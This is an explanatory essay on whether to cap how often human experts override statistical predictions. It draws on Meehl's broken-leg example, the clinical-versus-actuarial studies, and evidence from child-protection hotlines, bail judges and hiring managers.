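# Limiting expert overrides of statistical predictions: how many exceptions to allow

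## What is an override, and why allow any?

Statistical models help to decide which defendants wait for trial at home, which families get a visit from a social worker and how much stock a shop orders. A model here is any fixed procedure that turns recorded data into a prediction or recommendation, from a points table on a card to a machine-learning system. In many of these settings, someone with experience of the work makes the final decision. An override occurs when this expert replaces the model's answer in a particular case with a different one. Overrides let experts use facts that the model lacks, but they also introduce the experts' own mistakes. One proposed restraint is a quota, a fixed maximum number of overrides for each expert, period or batch of cases. A quota might lead experts to choose their exceptions better, or it might only give them fewer chances to make mistakes. Either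 effect can improve the results, so the two are easy to confuse.

### A case from child protection

Teams of social workers in a large Colorado county meet every weekday morning to review reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. About five people hear an account of the call, look up the family's history and decide whether to send an investigator. They send one for roughly 30 per cent of reports. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a trial in which the teams could also consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for some families.

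The score comes from a statistical model. Its designers used about 500,000 records of past reports, with several hundred facts available for each, to estimate the weights that best predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Most of the predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with child protection. For a new report, the computer uses the same weights to calculate a probability, which it converts to a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5 per cent, a score of 15 means 14 per cent, and a score of 20 means 48 per cent. The model separates cases fairly well. If one child who later entered foster care and one who did not are chosen at random, the first has the higher score about 76 times in 100.

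The score does not reflect the allegation, because the text of new reports does not go to the state servers. The model relies mainly on the family's past, while the team has just heard what the caller said. The workers' training included examples of when this matters. A child with no history of contact may have a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history will probably have a high score, but the team should still not send anyone if what the caller describes is not legally abuse or neglect.

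Colorado gave its teams a number but no instructions, so it is unclear exactly which of their decisions count as overrides. Overrides are easier to identify in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's tool, which labels a call a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's score for placement outside the home is 18 or more. A call worker can still decide against an investigation, which is clearly an override, but only with a supervisor's approval.

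An expert can override a prediction without thinking it is wrong. The Colorado model predicts foster care, for example, and a team may accept that a child is at high risk of it but doubt that one more visit would help. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about Allegheny County, where the predicted risk is one of several considerations and workers may trust the score without acting on it. Such overrides are hard to mark as right or wrong because the expert is judging something other than the risk the model predicts.

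### Private information and the broken leg

What the caller said is the team's private information, meaning anything relevant that the expert knows and the model does not use. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), a theoretical paper, separates this information from what the algorithm uses. The algorithm takes the recorded characteristics of a case, X, and either recommends one of two treatments or makes no recommendation. The decision-maker, who also has some information, U, that never enters the algorithm, receives this output and then decides. The decision-maker in the paper does not see X directly, but real experts often do. The Colorado workers, for example, could look up nearly everything behind the score.

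The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override in the 1950s. A formula predicts very well whether a certain man will go to the cinema in a given week. Then he breaks his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so its prediction doesn't change, but anyone who has heard about the accident should predict that he will stay home. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare fact that the model leaves out makes its prediction clearly wrong.

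It matters in this example that broken legs are rare. The formula's builders could add a column for them, but so few men in their records would have one that the builders could hardly tell from the data what weight to give it. Anyone can see without data that someone in a cast up to the hip will probably skip the film.

Most private information is less decisive than that, and sometimes the expert has none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe how the facts in the model can relate to the facts available to the expert. The two sets may be identical, share nothing, or overlap in part, or one may contain the other. If they are identical, the expert has no private information, and an override can only be a different weighing of the same facts. The Colorado teams had nearly all the facts in the model, plus some that it lacked.

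What experts notice beyond a model's data can be very useful. Dawes and colleagues mention an intensive-care study in which a specialist who had examined the patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for physiology and chronic illness. They add that its successor, APACHE-III, later outperformed such judgement. An expert's advantage may not last, since modellers can try to record what the doctors noticed and include it in the next version.

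Some evidence suggests that experts can tell when a model has gone wrong. In Allegheny County, a technical fault distorted some of the tool's inputs, so for a time it showed scores that were wrong, usually by a little. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers followed the tool less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills randomised whether teams could see the score for 4,681 children and left the teams full discretion. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams could see it. The researchers estimate that the teams with the score probably did better than the score alone would have.

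That last comparison is indirect because a trial arm that based decisions on the score alone was neither legal nor feasible. The setting also favours discretion because the model omits the allegation, so its users have a lot to add.

In other settings, an expert may have much less to add and still override just as readily. A caseworker may depart from a score because of what the caller said, or because she gives too much weight to something the score already includes, and the two overrides look the same to an outsider. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, raise the same question about bail judges, whose overrides may add valuable private information or reintroduce human biases and mistakes.

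### Why the model is the default

Experts carry the burden of proof because of their record against models. Dawes and colleagues report that statistical methods have consistently done better than experts when both used exactly the same data, which was Meehl's condition for a fair comparison. Including looser comparisons, they counted close to 140 studies by 1993, on subjects from football results to liver disease, and only a handful leaned towards the expert.

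Meehl's rule also affects how much the exceptions prove. An expert who has extra facts and beats a model may have won because of those facts, and the model might have won had someone added them to it. But Dawes and colleagues list several cases in which experts had extra facts and still lost, and the difference in information can't explain those losses. So having private information does not by itself make someone's judgement better than the model's prediction, and a long tradition in psychology holds that experts see exceptions in far too many cases.

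This is a reason to keep a model's prediction unless somebody has good grounds to change it, and to judge each change against the prediction it replaced. It doesn't show that the model is right about the man with the broken leg.

### Four policies

An organisation that starts from the model can limit overrides by number, by size, by both or not at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) compares the basic policies in an experiment. Participants forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised mathematics test. They could use a statistical model, and were told that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Each of four groups had different rules for departing from the model.

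| Policy | Cases the expert may change | Size of each change | Version in the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | None | None | The model's 20 forecasts stand |
| Free overrides | All | Any | Participants see each forecast and use it as much as they like |
| Quota | Up to a fixed number | Any | Participants may replace 10 of the 20 forecasts |
| Size limit | All | Up to a fixed amount | Participants may move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles |

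The setup does not exactly match working life. Except in the free-override group, participants first chose whether to use the model, and those who declined relied on their own forecasts throughout. An employee whose firm has adopted a model may not have that choice.

A quota limits how many forecasts the expert can change, while a size limit restricts how much the expert can change each one. Under a size limit, the expert can adjust every forecast but can't respond fully to a broken leg, which may require a change far larger than the limit. A quota allows the full change but makes the expert choose which forecasts to override. The expert need not use the whole quota, so a quota of ten has no effect on someone who would have overridden only six times. A size limit is meaningless for yes/no predictions, because the only possible change is from one answer to the other.

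### When overriding pays

With yes/no predictions, simple counting gives the effect of any set of overrides. To override is to flip the model's answer. An override is therefore right exactly when the model was wrong, and wrong exactly when the model was right. Each right override adds one correct answer to the total and each wrong one removes one, which gives the accounting rule:

accuracy after overrides = model's accuracy + (right overrides − wrong overrides) ÷ number of cases

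Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and an expert overrides 100 of them. If 60 of the overrides are right and 40 are wrong, accuracy rises from 80 to 82 per cent. If 40 are right and 60 are wrong, accuracy falls to 78 per cent.

The share of overrides that turn out better than the model's own answer is the override hit rate. Write k for the number of overrides and h for the hit rate. Right minus wrong is then kh − k(1 − h), or k(2h − 1), which is above zero only when h is above one half. If both kinds of error cost the same, overriding pays only when more than half of the overrides are right. (Where a missed case of abuse costs more than a needless visit, the break-even point moves.)

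Getting even half of overrides right is hard when the model is accurate. Someone who overrides this 80-per-cent-accurate model in cases picked at random will be right only 20 per cent of the time, because the model is wrong only 20 per cent of the time. In 1,000 cases, a hundred such overrides produce 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 74 per cent. To keep accuracy at 80 per cent, the expert has to find a group of cases in which the model is wrong half the time, or two and a half times as often as usual. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, random overrides are right only 5 per cent of the time, and to avoid lowering accuracy the expert has to find cases in which the model fails ten times as often as usual.

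Being a good judge in general is not enough either. Suppose an expert working alone is right in 70 per cent of cases and makes errors unrelated to the model's. The two will disagree in 38 per cent of cases, with the expert right in 14 per cent and the model right in 24 per cent. An expert who overrides at every disagreement therefore has a hit rate of 14 in 38, or about 37 per cent, and lowers accuracy from the model's 80 per cent to the expert's own 70 per cent. The same expert could still improve on the model by overriding only where the private information is strong.

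The more certain a model's prediction, the stronger the evidence needed to override it. Suppose the formula gives Meehl's man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema, or odds of nine to one. To bring the chance below half, a new fact has to be more than nine times as likely in a week when he stays at home as in a week when he goes. A broken leg easily meets that condition. But suppose he complains of being tired, which he does twice as often in weeks when he stays at home. That lowers the odds to four and a half to one, so he still has an 82 per cent chance of going. The prediction should stand, even though the tiredness is real, relevant and missing from the formula.

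An override of a numerical forecast is an adjustment with a size and a direction. It is a hit if the adjusted forecast is closer to the outcome than the model's. One very bad adjustment can outweigh many small good ones, so a hit rate above half does not guarantee that overrides improve accuracy overall.

For yes/no predictions, the formula also separates two possible effects of a quota. The expert with 100 overrides and a hit rate of 40 per cent loses the organisation 20 correct answers. A quota of 20 with the same hit rate cuts the loss to 4. This is damage limitation, and if the expert's hit rate stays below one half, it can never do better than a ban, which would eliminate the loss. If the expert instead keeps the 20 overrides for the clearest cases and the hit rate rises to 70 per cent, the overrides add 8 correct answers. This improvement in the choice of cases is the selection effect,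 and for this expert it is the only way a quota can beat the model alone.

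## Where does the claim that experts see too many exceptions come from?

A quota can improve the choice of overrides only if experts can tell which cases are exceptional. Paul Meehl raised this difficulty in a short 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A clinic that tells its staff to follow the formula except on special occasions hasn't said who identifies those occasions. If the staff do, the clinic still depends on their judgement, but now about which cases are exceptions.

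Meehl thought that counting could show whether clinicians see too many exceptions. Near the end of his 1954 book, he imagines a clinician who looks at a table of past results and objects, "This one is different." *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), a re-examination of Meehl's case, quotes Meehl's reply that someone should check how often the clinician is right when he feels this way, and ignore him if the table still does better. In a 1957 paper, Meehl advised departing from the formula when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg" and otherwise "very, very seldom".

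### Experts who had the model to hand

Most comparisons of experts with models can't show how often experts are right when they override a model, because the experts made their predictions without seeing the model's. Only a few researchers have given experts a model, or its predictions, and let them override the model.

In the best-known case, Meehl collected the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, and had 29 clinical psychologists judge from the profiles alone who was psychotic and who was neurotic (Goldberg, *Man versus Model of Man*, 1970). Lewis Goldberg's model for the same task added three of the test's scales and subtracted two others. According to *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989), the model was right for 70 per cent of patients, while the psychologists averaged 62 per cent and the best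 of them reached 67. Judges who also received the model's output improved, but none matched the model.

In *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, Leli and Filskov (1984) used intelligence tests from 12 people with brain damage and 12 without. Experienced clinicians and trainee psychologists judged which tests showed deterioration. The model, which weighted and combined two measures from the test, was 83 per cent accurate. The 1989 paper gives the clinicians' results with and without the model's answer. Applying the accounting rule for yes/no predictions to these results gives the balance of wrong and right overrides.

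| Clinicians | Right without the model | Right with the model | Excess of wrong overrides over right ones, per 100 cases | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 68% | 15 | 35% |
| Experienced | 58% | 75% | 8 | 40% |

The last column follows from the model's accuracy. The model was wrong in 17 cases per 100, so at most 17 overrides per 100 cases could be correct. If the inexperienced group made all 17 and still got 15 fewer cases right than the model, they must also have made 32 wrong overrides, so 17 of their 49 overrides would have been correct. With fewer correct overrides, the proportion would be lower. So well under half of each group's overrides were correct, however often they overrode the model.

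The sample has only 24 tests, though, so each test is worth about four percentage points, and the experienced clinicians each fell short by two tests. The calculation also assumes that the model was right for 83 per cent of these 24 people, but Leli and Filskov give that figure as the rate from their 1979 paper.

In a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants had to pick the winners of an annual baseball award for the most valuable player. According to Dawes and colleagues, the researchers correctly told everyone that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who always followed this rule would have got 14 answers right. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14, but the less knowledgeable group did better and reported using the rule more often.

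Some of the baseball experts may have remembered who won, an advantage the psychologists lacked. The experts still predicted less accurately than a rule that used only one fact. However, the researchers measured expertise with a test of baseball rules and terminology, and knowledge of these is very different from professional experience.

### From a finding to a conjecture

Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a model "identify too many 'exceptions'", meaning that more of their changes to the model's answers are wrong than right. They conjectured that clinicians who overrode more conservatively might do better than the model, but they said that nobody had studied this adequately, and they did not propose a quota.

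The conjecture goes further than the finding because it assumes that the overrides conservative clinicians give up would be mostly the wrong ones. The experiments gave only combined totals for all overrides, so they couldn't show whether the clinicians' most confident overrides were any better than the rest.

The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout turned the finding into a warning for everyone who uses a model. In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (2002), they wrote that experts with permission to override "inevitably find more broken leg examples than there really are". They cited work by Goldberg and by Leli and Filskov, and a 1966 review by Jack Sawyer. "Inevitably" is a strong claim to base on three works. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, a chapter of their 2005 book, they cite the same works but write "typically" instead.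 Dawes and colleagues, who shared the conclusion, admitted in 1993 that "the number of contexts studied is small".

### Is the model right whenever an expert disagrees?

Besides the experiments, Bishop and Trout offer an argument against what they call selective defection, or departing from a model only in chosen cases. If a model is more reliable than an expert, they reason, it is more likely to be right when the two disagree. So an expert who keeps overriding the model will make the predictions less reliable in the long run.

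For yes/no predictions, this holds for all the disagreements taken together, but it need not hold for a particular kind of disagreement, and a selective expert overrides only in some. In the earlier example, an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees with an 80-per-cent-accurate model in 38 cases out of 100. Suppose that 10 of the 38 arise because the expert has information that the model doesn't use, and that the expert is right in 8 of the 10. If the expert overrides only in those 10 cases, accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, even though the expert is less accurate than the model overall.

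Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, argue from study results that clinicians tend to be wrong when they override the model. If clinicians were usually right when they did this, they would be more accurate than the model overall. But of 136 studies, 64 favoured the model, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinicians.

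The arithmetic is sound, but it shows a little less than they say. Equal accuracy implies that the clinician was right in about half of the disagreements, and close to half the studies found roughly equal accuracy, though a gap of nearly ten percentage points could still count as equal. A disagreement is also not the same as an override, because a clinician who never saw the model's prediction had no chance to reconsider and accept it.

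Grove and Meehl acknowledge part of this problem. Some disagreements between clinician and model, "perhaps most of them", have nothing to do with special circumstances. They arise because the clinician weighs the same facts less well than the model does, or weighs them differently from one day to the next. Deliberate exceptions might be right more often than not, but these ordinary errors could hide that.

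### Exceptions mixed with inconsistency

For each of the 29 psychologists, Goldberg had already fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from 11 scale scores, without using any information about who was really psychotic. Each equation applied a psychologist's usual weighting of the scales consistently. If the psychologists departed from that weighting for good reasons, their ratings should have been more accurate than the equations' predictions. But the typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the true diagnoses, compared with .31 for the equation's predictions.

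His formula splits the difference between the two into a cost and a benefit:

equation's advantage = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear equation, and Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's own equation. G measures how closely the two equations agree. C compares the part of the ratings that the judge's equation misses with the part of the diagnoses that the best equation misses, and it is positive if the two tend to match.

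For the typical judge across all 861 patients, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The first term is about .07, the accuracy the judge lost by departing from a fixed weighting. The second is about .05, the accuracy the judge gained because some of the departures followed a real pattern. So the departures did contain information, but they lowered accuracy overall.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 judges for each patient cancels much of the inconsistency. The average rating did slightly better than the equation fitted to it, with a correlation of .35 against .33. Dawes and colleagues explain clinicians' failure to improve on models by saying that the part of judgement the models don't capture is unrelated to accuracy. Goldberg's figures are slightly more favourable to the judges, but his simple model still reached .44, above both the judges' average rating and the best individual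 judge, at .39.

An expert who starts from the model's answers and changes only a few has an advantage over these judges. The expert's inconsistency affects only the changed answers, so whether the expert does better or worse than the model depends entirely on those.

### Experts with nothing to add

Both sets of clinicians worked from much the same material as the model. Goldberg's judges saw some scales that his model didn't use, but these added very little, since the best linear equation with all 11 scales had a correlation of .46 with the diagnoses, against .44 for the simple model. Leli and Filskov's clinicians had the test results that the model's two measures came from. Neither group had met the patients or heard anything about their lives.

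Recht shows why experts can hardly win under these conditions. Sort the cases into groups with identical records. For each possible record x, let nₓ be the number of cases with that record, qₓ the share of them in which the outcome occurs, and pₓ the prediction for the group. If N is the total number of cases and S(p, y) is the score for predicting p when the outcome is y, then

average score = Σₓ (nₓ/N) · [qₓ·S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ)·S(pₓ, 0)]

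The best prediction for each group depends only on the group's rate, qₓ, and the scoring method. A model that estimates these rates well will therefore win "almost by definition", as Recht puts it.

Suppose 100 patients have the same test profile and 70 of them are psychotic. A perfect model would classify all 100 as psychotic. If a judge who has only the profiles marks ten patients as exceptions, the choice is no better than random, and on average seven of the ten exceptions will be wrong. In such a task, the judge should make no exceptions to the model.

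This limits what we can learn from the clinical experiments about experts who do have private information. For example, we can't learn how well a social worker chooses exceptions after hearing an allegation that was missing from the model's data. The experiments do show that experts will override predictions on little or no evidence, which is a danger in any workplace that allows overrides.

Recht's result is also limited to questions with a short list of possible answers, data that a machine can read, and evaluation by averages. It assumes that the future resembles the past, but Recht points out that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they stop working within years. Experts who notice that a model is out of date may have good reason to override it in many ordinary cases. Recht adds that a doctor or a judge often considers benefits to the individual that the scoring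 leaves out.

A weaker objection is that the old models were too simple. A sum of five scales or a single fact about league position leaves out a great deal, so experts should have found it easier to improve on, but they still failed. More complex models might also pick up some of what experts notice. Ganzach (1998), working on the same personality-test problem, cites Goldberg's results as evidence that nonlinear rules may predict something that linear ones miss.

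Some kinds of extra information make predictions worse. Bishop and Trout cite several studies in which people who read a file and held an unstructured interview predicted less accurately than people who only read the file.

An exception can look stronger than it is, as happened in the psychology department at the University of Oregon. Robyn Dawes had found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55 per cent of the applicants the admissions committee considered and rejected, and none of those it accepted. The next year, according to Dawes and colleagues, he told the other members that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly passed on any applicant below it who seemed to have a particular strength that grades and test scores didn't reflect. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants got a rating high enough for a chance of admission. For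 each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength.

The test showed only whether the committee wanted these applicants, so it doesn't prove that they would have done badly. But it does suggest that a person who reads one file at a time, without comparing it to the others, can mistake a common strength for a rare one.

### How clear must an exception be?

Grove and Meehl say the broken leg is such a safe exception because anyone can check that the man is in a cast, and everyone knows how a cast limits his movements. Neither is true of most exceptions in parole or psychotherapy. The clinician has to infer both that a patient is under some special influence and what that influence will do, and either inference could be wrong.

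Bishop and Trout ask for a well-supported theory before an expert overrides a model. A review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as a theory that explains both why the model works and why it would fail in the case at hand. A colleague of theirs built a model to predict whether people convicted of child sexual abuse would reoffend, and admitted that users should correct it if it gives dead people any chance of reoffending. Medicine has less extreme cases. One model predicts the spread of prostate cancer from the patient's age, a blood test, a tissue score and a scan, and doctors understand well why all of these except age help to predict it. A specialist with that kind of knowledge can sometimes improve on a model, especially by using a fact that it omits.

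Without such a theory, Bishop and Trout recommend that people resist overriding "well beyond what intuitively seems reasonable". They also want experts to return to the model for the next case, since each override may weaken the habit of using it. This is sensible advice for someone who overrides too often, but it sets no limit on the resistance, so experts must still decide how much is enough, which is the problem Meehl described in 1957.

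Justified exceptions may also be more common than the broken-leg example suggests. Grove and Meehl point out that many facts, each rare, can together affect a sizeable group of people. One patient has a broken leg, another has just inherited money, and a third has a sister arriving from abroad. If so, a limit that blocks nearly all overrides would also block many good ones.

They suggested teaching clinicians that the model usually does better, and that they can occasionally improve on it if they set a "high threshold" for overriding it. They also saw that if clinicians keep making their own predictions and merely stop allowing for special circumstances, they may lose their best departures from the model and keep the ones that come from inconsistency. Grove and Meehl called this a very important research question, and in 1996 they knew of no study that addressed it.

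## Do judges, hiring managers and caseworkers override too often?

The clinicians in the early experiments had almost no private information. Researchers have since studied experts who have more, in bail courts, in recruitment offices and at a child-abuse hotline. Experts override often in all three settings, but it is harder to say whether they override too often, because that depends on what would have happened if they had followed the model.

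The most detailed evidence comes from bail decisions. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges chose whether each defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A points-based model uses facts such as age and criminal record to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. It recommends detention if the score for a new arrest is 6, as in about 16 per cent of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, usually with regular check-ins.

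The judges receive the scores in a report that also contains facts the model doesn't use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. They generally decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video link and usually lasts less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore read most of what the judges had read. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all recommendations.

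### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts soon find out whether released defendants commit misconduct, including those a judge released against the model's recommendation. But if a judge jails someone the model recommended releasing, nobody can find out what he would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, call this the selective label problem. Researchers can't simply assume he would have behaved like released defendants who look the same on paper, because the judge may have jailed him for a reason missing from the data.

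The share of judges who did worse than the model could be anything from zero to 98 per cent, depending on how many of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and colleagues found this range by testing the two extreme assumptions, that none of them would have and that all of them would have.

Judges also differ in strictness. The most lenient in this city released more than 95 per cent of defendants and the strictest just over 70 per cent. Strict judges may see less misconduct because they jail more defendants. Counting right and wrong overrides doesn't solve this, because only about 16 per cent of released defendants committed misconduct. Most overrides towards release would therefore count as right and most towards detention as wrong, however carelessly the judge chose them.

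The researchers therefore compare each judge with the model at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

When a judge and a model release the same share of defendants, the judge's choices lead to more misconduct than the model's exactly when the override hit rate, the share of overrides that are right, is below half. Suppose each releases 80 of 100 defendants but they disagree about ten. The judge releases five whom the model would detain, and two of them commit misconduct. The judge also jails five whom the model would release, and one of them would have committed misconduct. The judge was right about four of the ten, and the judge's choices lead to one more case of misconduct than the model's.

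That still leaves the unseen outcomes. Here the researchers make use of the court's rota. Judges take turns on shifts around the clock, so among people arrested at the same time and place, it is close to chance which judge each one gets. The method works like this:

1. Take every defendant at or below a certain risk score, for instance everyone whom the model recommends releasing. Because of the rota, each judge has dealt with a similar mix of these people.
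2. For each judge, work out what share of the group went home, and what share of those committed misconduct.
3. Estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group had gone home. A judge who released everyone in it would show this directly, since no outcomes would be missing. If no judge did, draw a line through all the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent.
4. Repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the model's misconduct rate at any release rate.

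Extending the lines gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent for the defendants whom the model recommends releasing and 14.7 per cent for all defendants. These estimates assume that the pattern among the judges continues up to a release rate of 100 per cent, but the lines don't have to be extended far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers also extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that. At least 87 per cent of the judges still did worse than the model.

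### Most judges did worse than the model

In the main analysis, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the model and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the model's at the same release rate, a relative increase of about 15 per cent.

The researchers also estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about two-fifths to nearly all. Another comparison also suggests that the judges did worse than chance on average. Released defendants committed misconduct in 15.9 per cent of cases, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent for all defendants. If both figures are right, the defendants whom the judges jailed were on average less likely to commit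 misconduct than those they released.

When the researchers replaced the city's model, which only adds up points, with a better machine-learning model trained on the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the model rose to 95 per cent.

### What the better judges did differently

Judges who performed better in the first half of the period also tended to perform better in the second, so the differences between them are not just luck. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, the correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. An organisation could in principle use such records to give discretion only to experts who have performed well, although the researchers warn that most individual estimates are too imprecise to identify a particular judge's performance.

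To find out what separates good judges from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues split them into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They counted a judge as high-skill if the estimated chance of doing worse than the model was below 90 per cent, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who do slightly worse than the model. Overall, though, the high-skill judges' decisions led to 1.5 points less misconduct than the model's, and the low-skill judges' led to 3.5 points more.

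The two groups overrode equally often, and for defendants with similar risk scores and records. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation made no detectable difference. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The difference seems to lie in how judges use private information. In a test similar to Goldberg's with the psychologists, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the original model used, then estimated how much misconduct those predicted decisions would have caused. The predicted decisions did about equally well for both groups, and slightly worse than the original model. But the high-skill judges' actual decisions did better than their predicted ones, while the low-skill judges' did worse. High-skill judges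 mostly had a good reason when they departed from their usual pattern, whereas the low-skill judges' departures were mostly noise.

Some of the noise is visible in the case reports. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which are weak predictors of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people with an aggravating factor on file, even though it predicts misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race, while the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

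Low-skill judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial at home, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, most of the extra detentions were of defendants whom the model recommended releasing, and misconduct rates barely changed.

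Better predictions may not explain all of the high-skill judges' advantage. These judges were more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol conditions, while the low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of the high-skill judges' success comes from the conditions they set for release.

### Exceptions to a hiring test

Outcomes are also missing in hiring, because a firm never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. The researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the person stayed, because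 the firms pay for several weeks of training and the typical worker leaves after about three months. The test was useful, as people hired after its introduction stayed about 25 per cent longer.

A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. For each manager's pool of applicants in a given month,

exception rate = [Y·g + R·(g + y)] ÷ the largest value possible for that pool

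where Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants left over. Suppose ten greens and ten yellows apply for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. Six greens are left over, so the top of the fraction is 1 × 6. If all five hires had been yellow, it would have been 5 × 10, so the exception rate is 6 in 50, or 12 per cent. The average in the data was 22 per cent. This can't be compared directly with the bail judges' 18 per cent, because it counts pairs of applicants in the wrong order, and an override rate counts cases.

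Managers may make many exceptions because they know a lot about applicants that the test misses, or because they have favourites or mistaken ideas about who will do well. More exceptions should lead to better hires in the first case and worse hires in the second. Hoffman and colleagues found worse hires. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6 per cent less time. They estimate that workers would stay about 15 per cent longer at a firm whose managers all made few exceptions (the tenth percentile) than at one whose managers all made many (the ninetieth).

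The data don't include job offers, which is a weakness. If every green applicant turns down the job and the manager hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception even though the manager followed the test. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

The researchers could also check some of the exceptions, because managers sometimes passed over an applicant and then hired the same person in a later month. The evidence of mistakes was clearest when managers had hired reds. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 per cent longer. Passed-over greens stayed only about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be chance.

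At the six firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. This does not support the idea that managers made exceptions to hire fast workers who would soon move on.

Hoffman and colleagues mention a cap on exceptions as one possible response. But their main result compares different managers, while a cap would change how many exceptions the same manager makes. The data can't show which exceptions that manager would drop, so they support a cap as a way to limit damage but leave open whether it would lead managers to choose their exceptions better.

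### A faulty score at the hotline

The evidence on call workers in Allegheny County is more favourable to experts. The technical fault in the county's tool made the risk scores too high for some calls and too low for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in 11,802 referrals. Workers overrode 34 per cent of the flags for mandatory investigation shown on their screens, and 43 per cent of those that the correct data would not have produced.

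They also noticed scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, and to around 30 per cent of the rest. The findings supported these choices, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

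These workers were in a good position to catch mistakes. The fault often replaced a fact about the family with a zero, and the workers could look up the true value in the county's records. Someone who sees a long history alongside a low score has an obvious reason to doubt the score, which makes this close to a broken-leg case. The bail judges rarely had such a clear reason to doubt a prediction.

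The results are also limited evidence about hit rates. The researchers treat the corrected score as the right answer, so the comparison can't show whether workers improve on a tool that is working properly. Workers overrode 34 per cent of flags, many of which may have been correct, and nobody knows how those families would have fared with an investigation.

Requiring a supervisor's approval may have prevented weak overrides of the flags. The researchers couldn't test this because the rule applied throughout. It can't be the whole explanation, since workers also corrected errors among calls with low scores, which they could investigate without approval.

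### Overriding often, overriding badly and wanting something else

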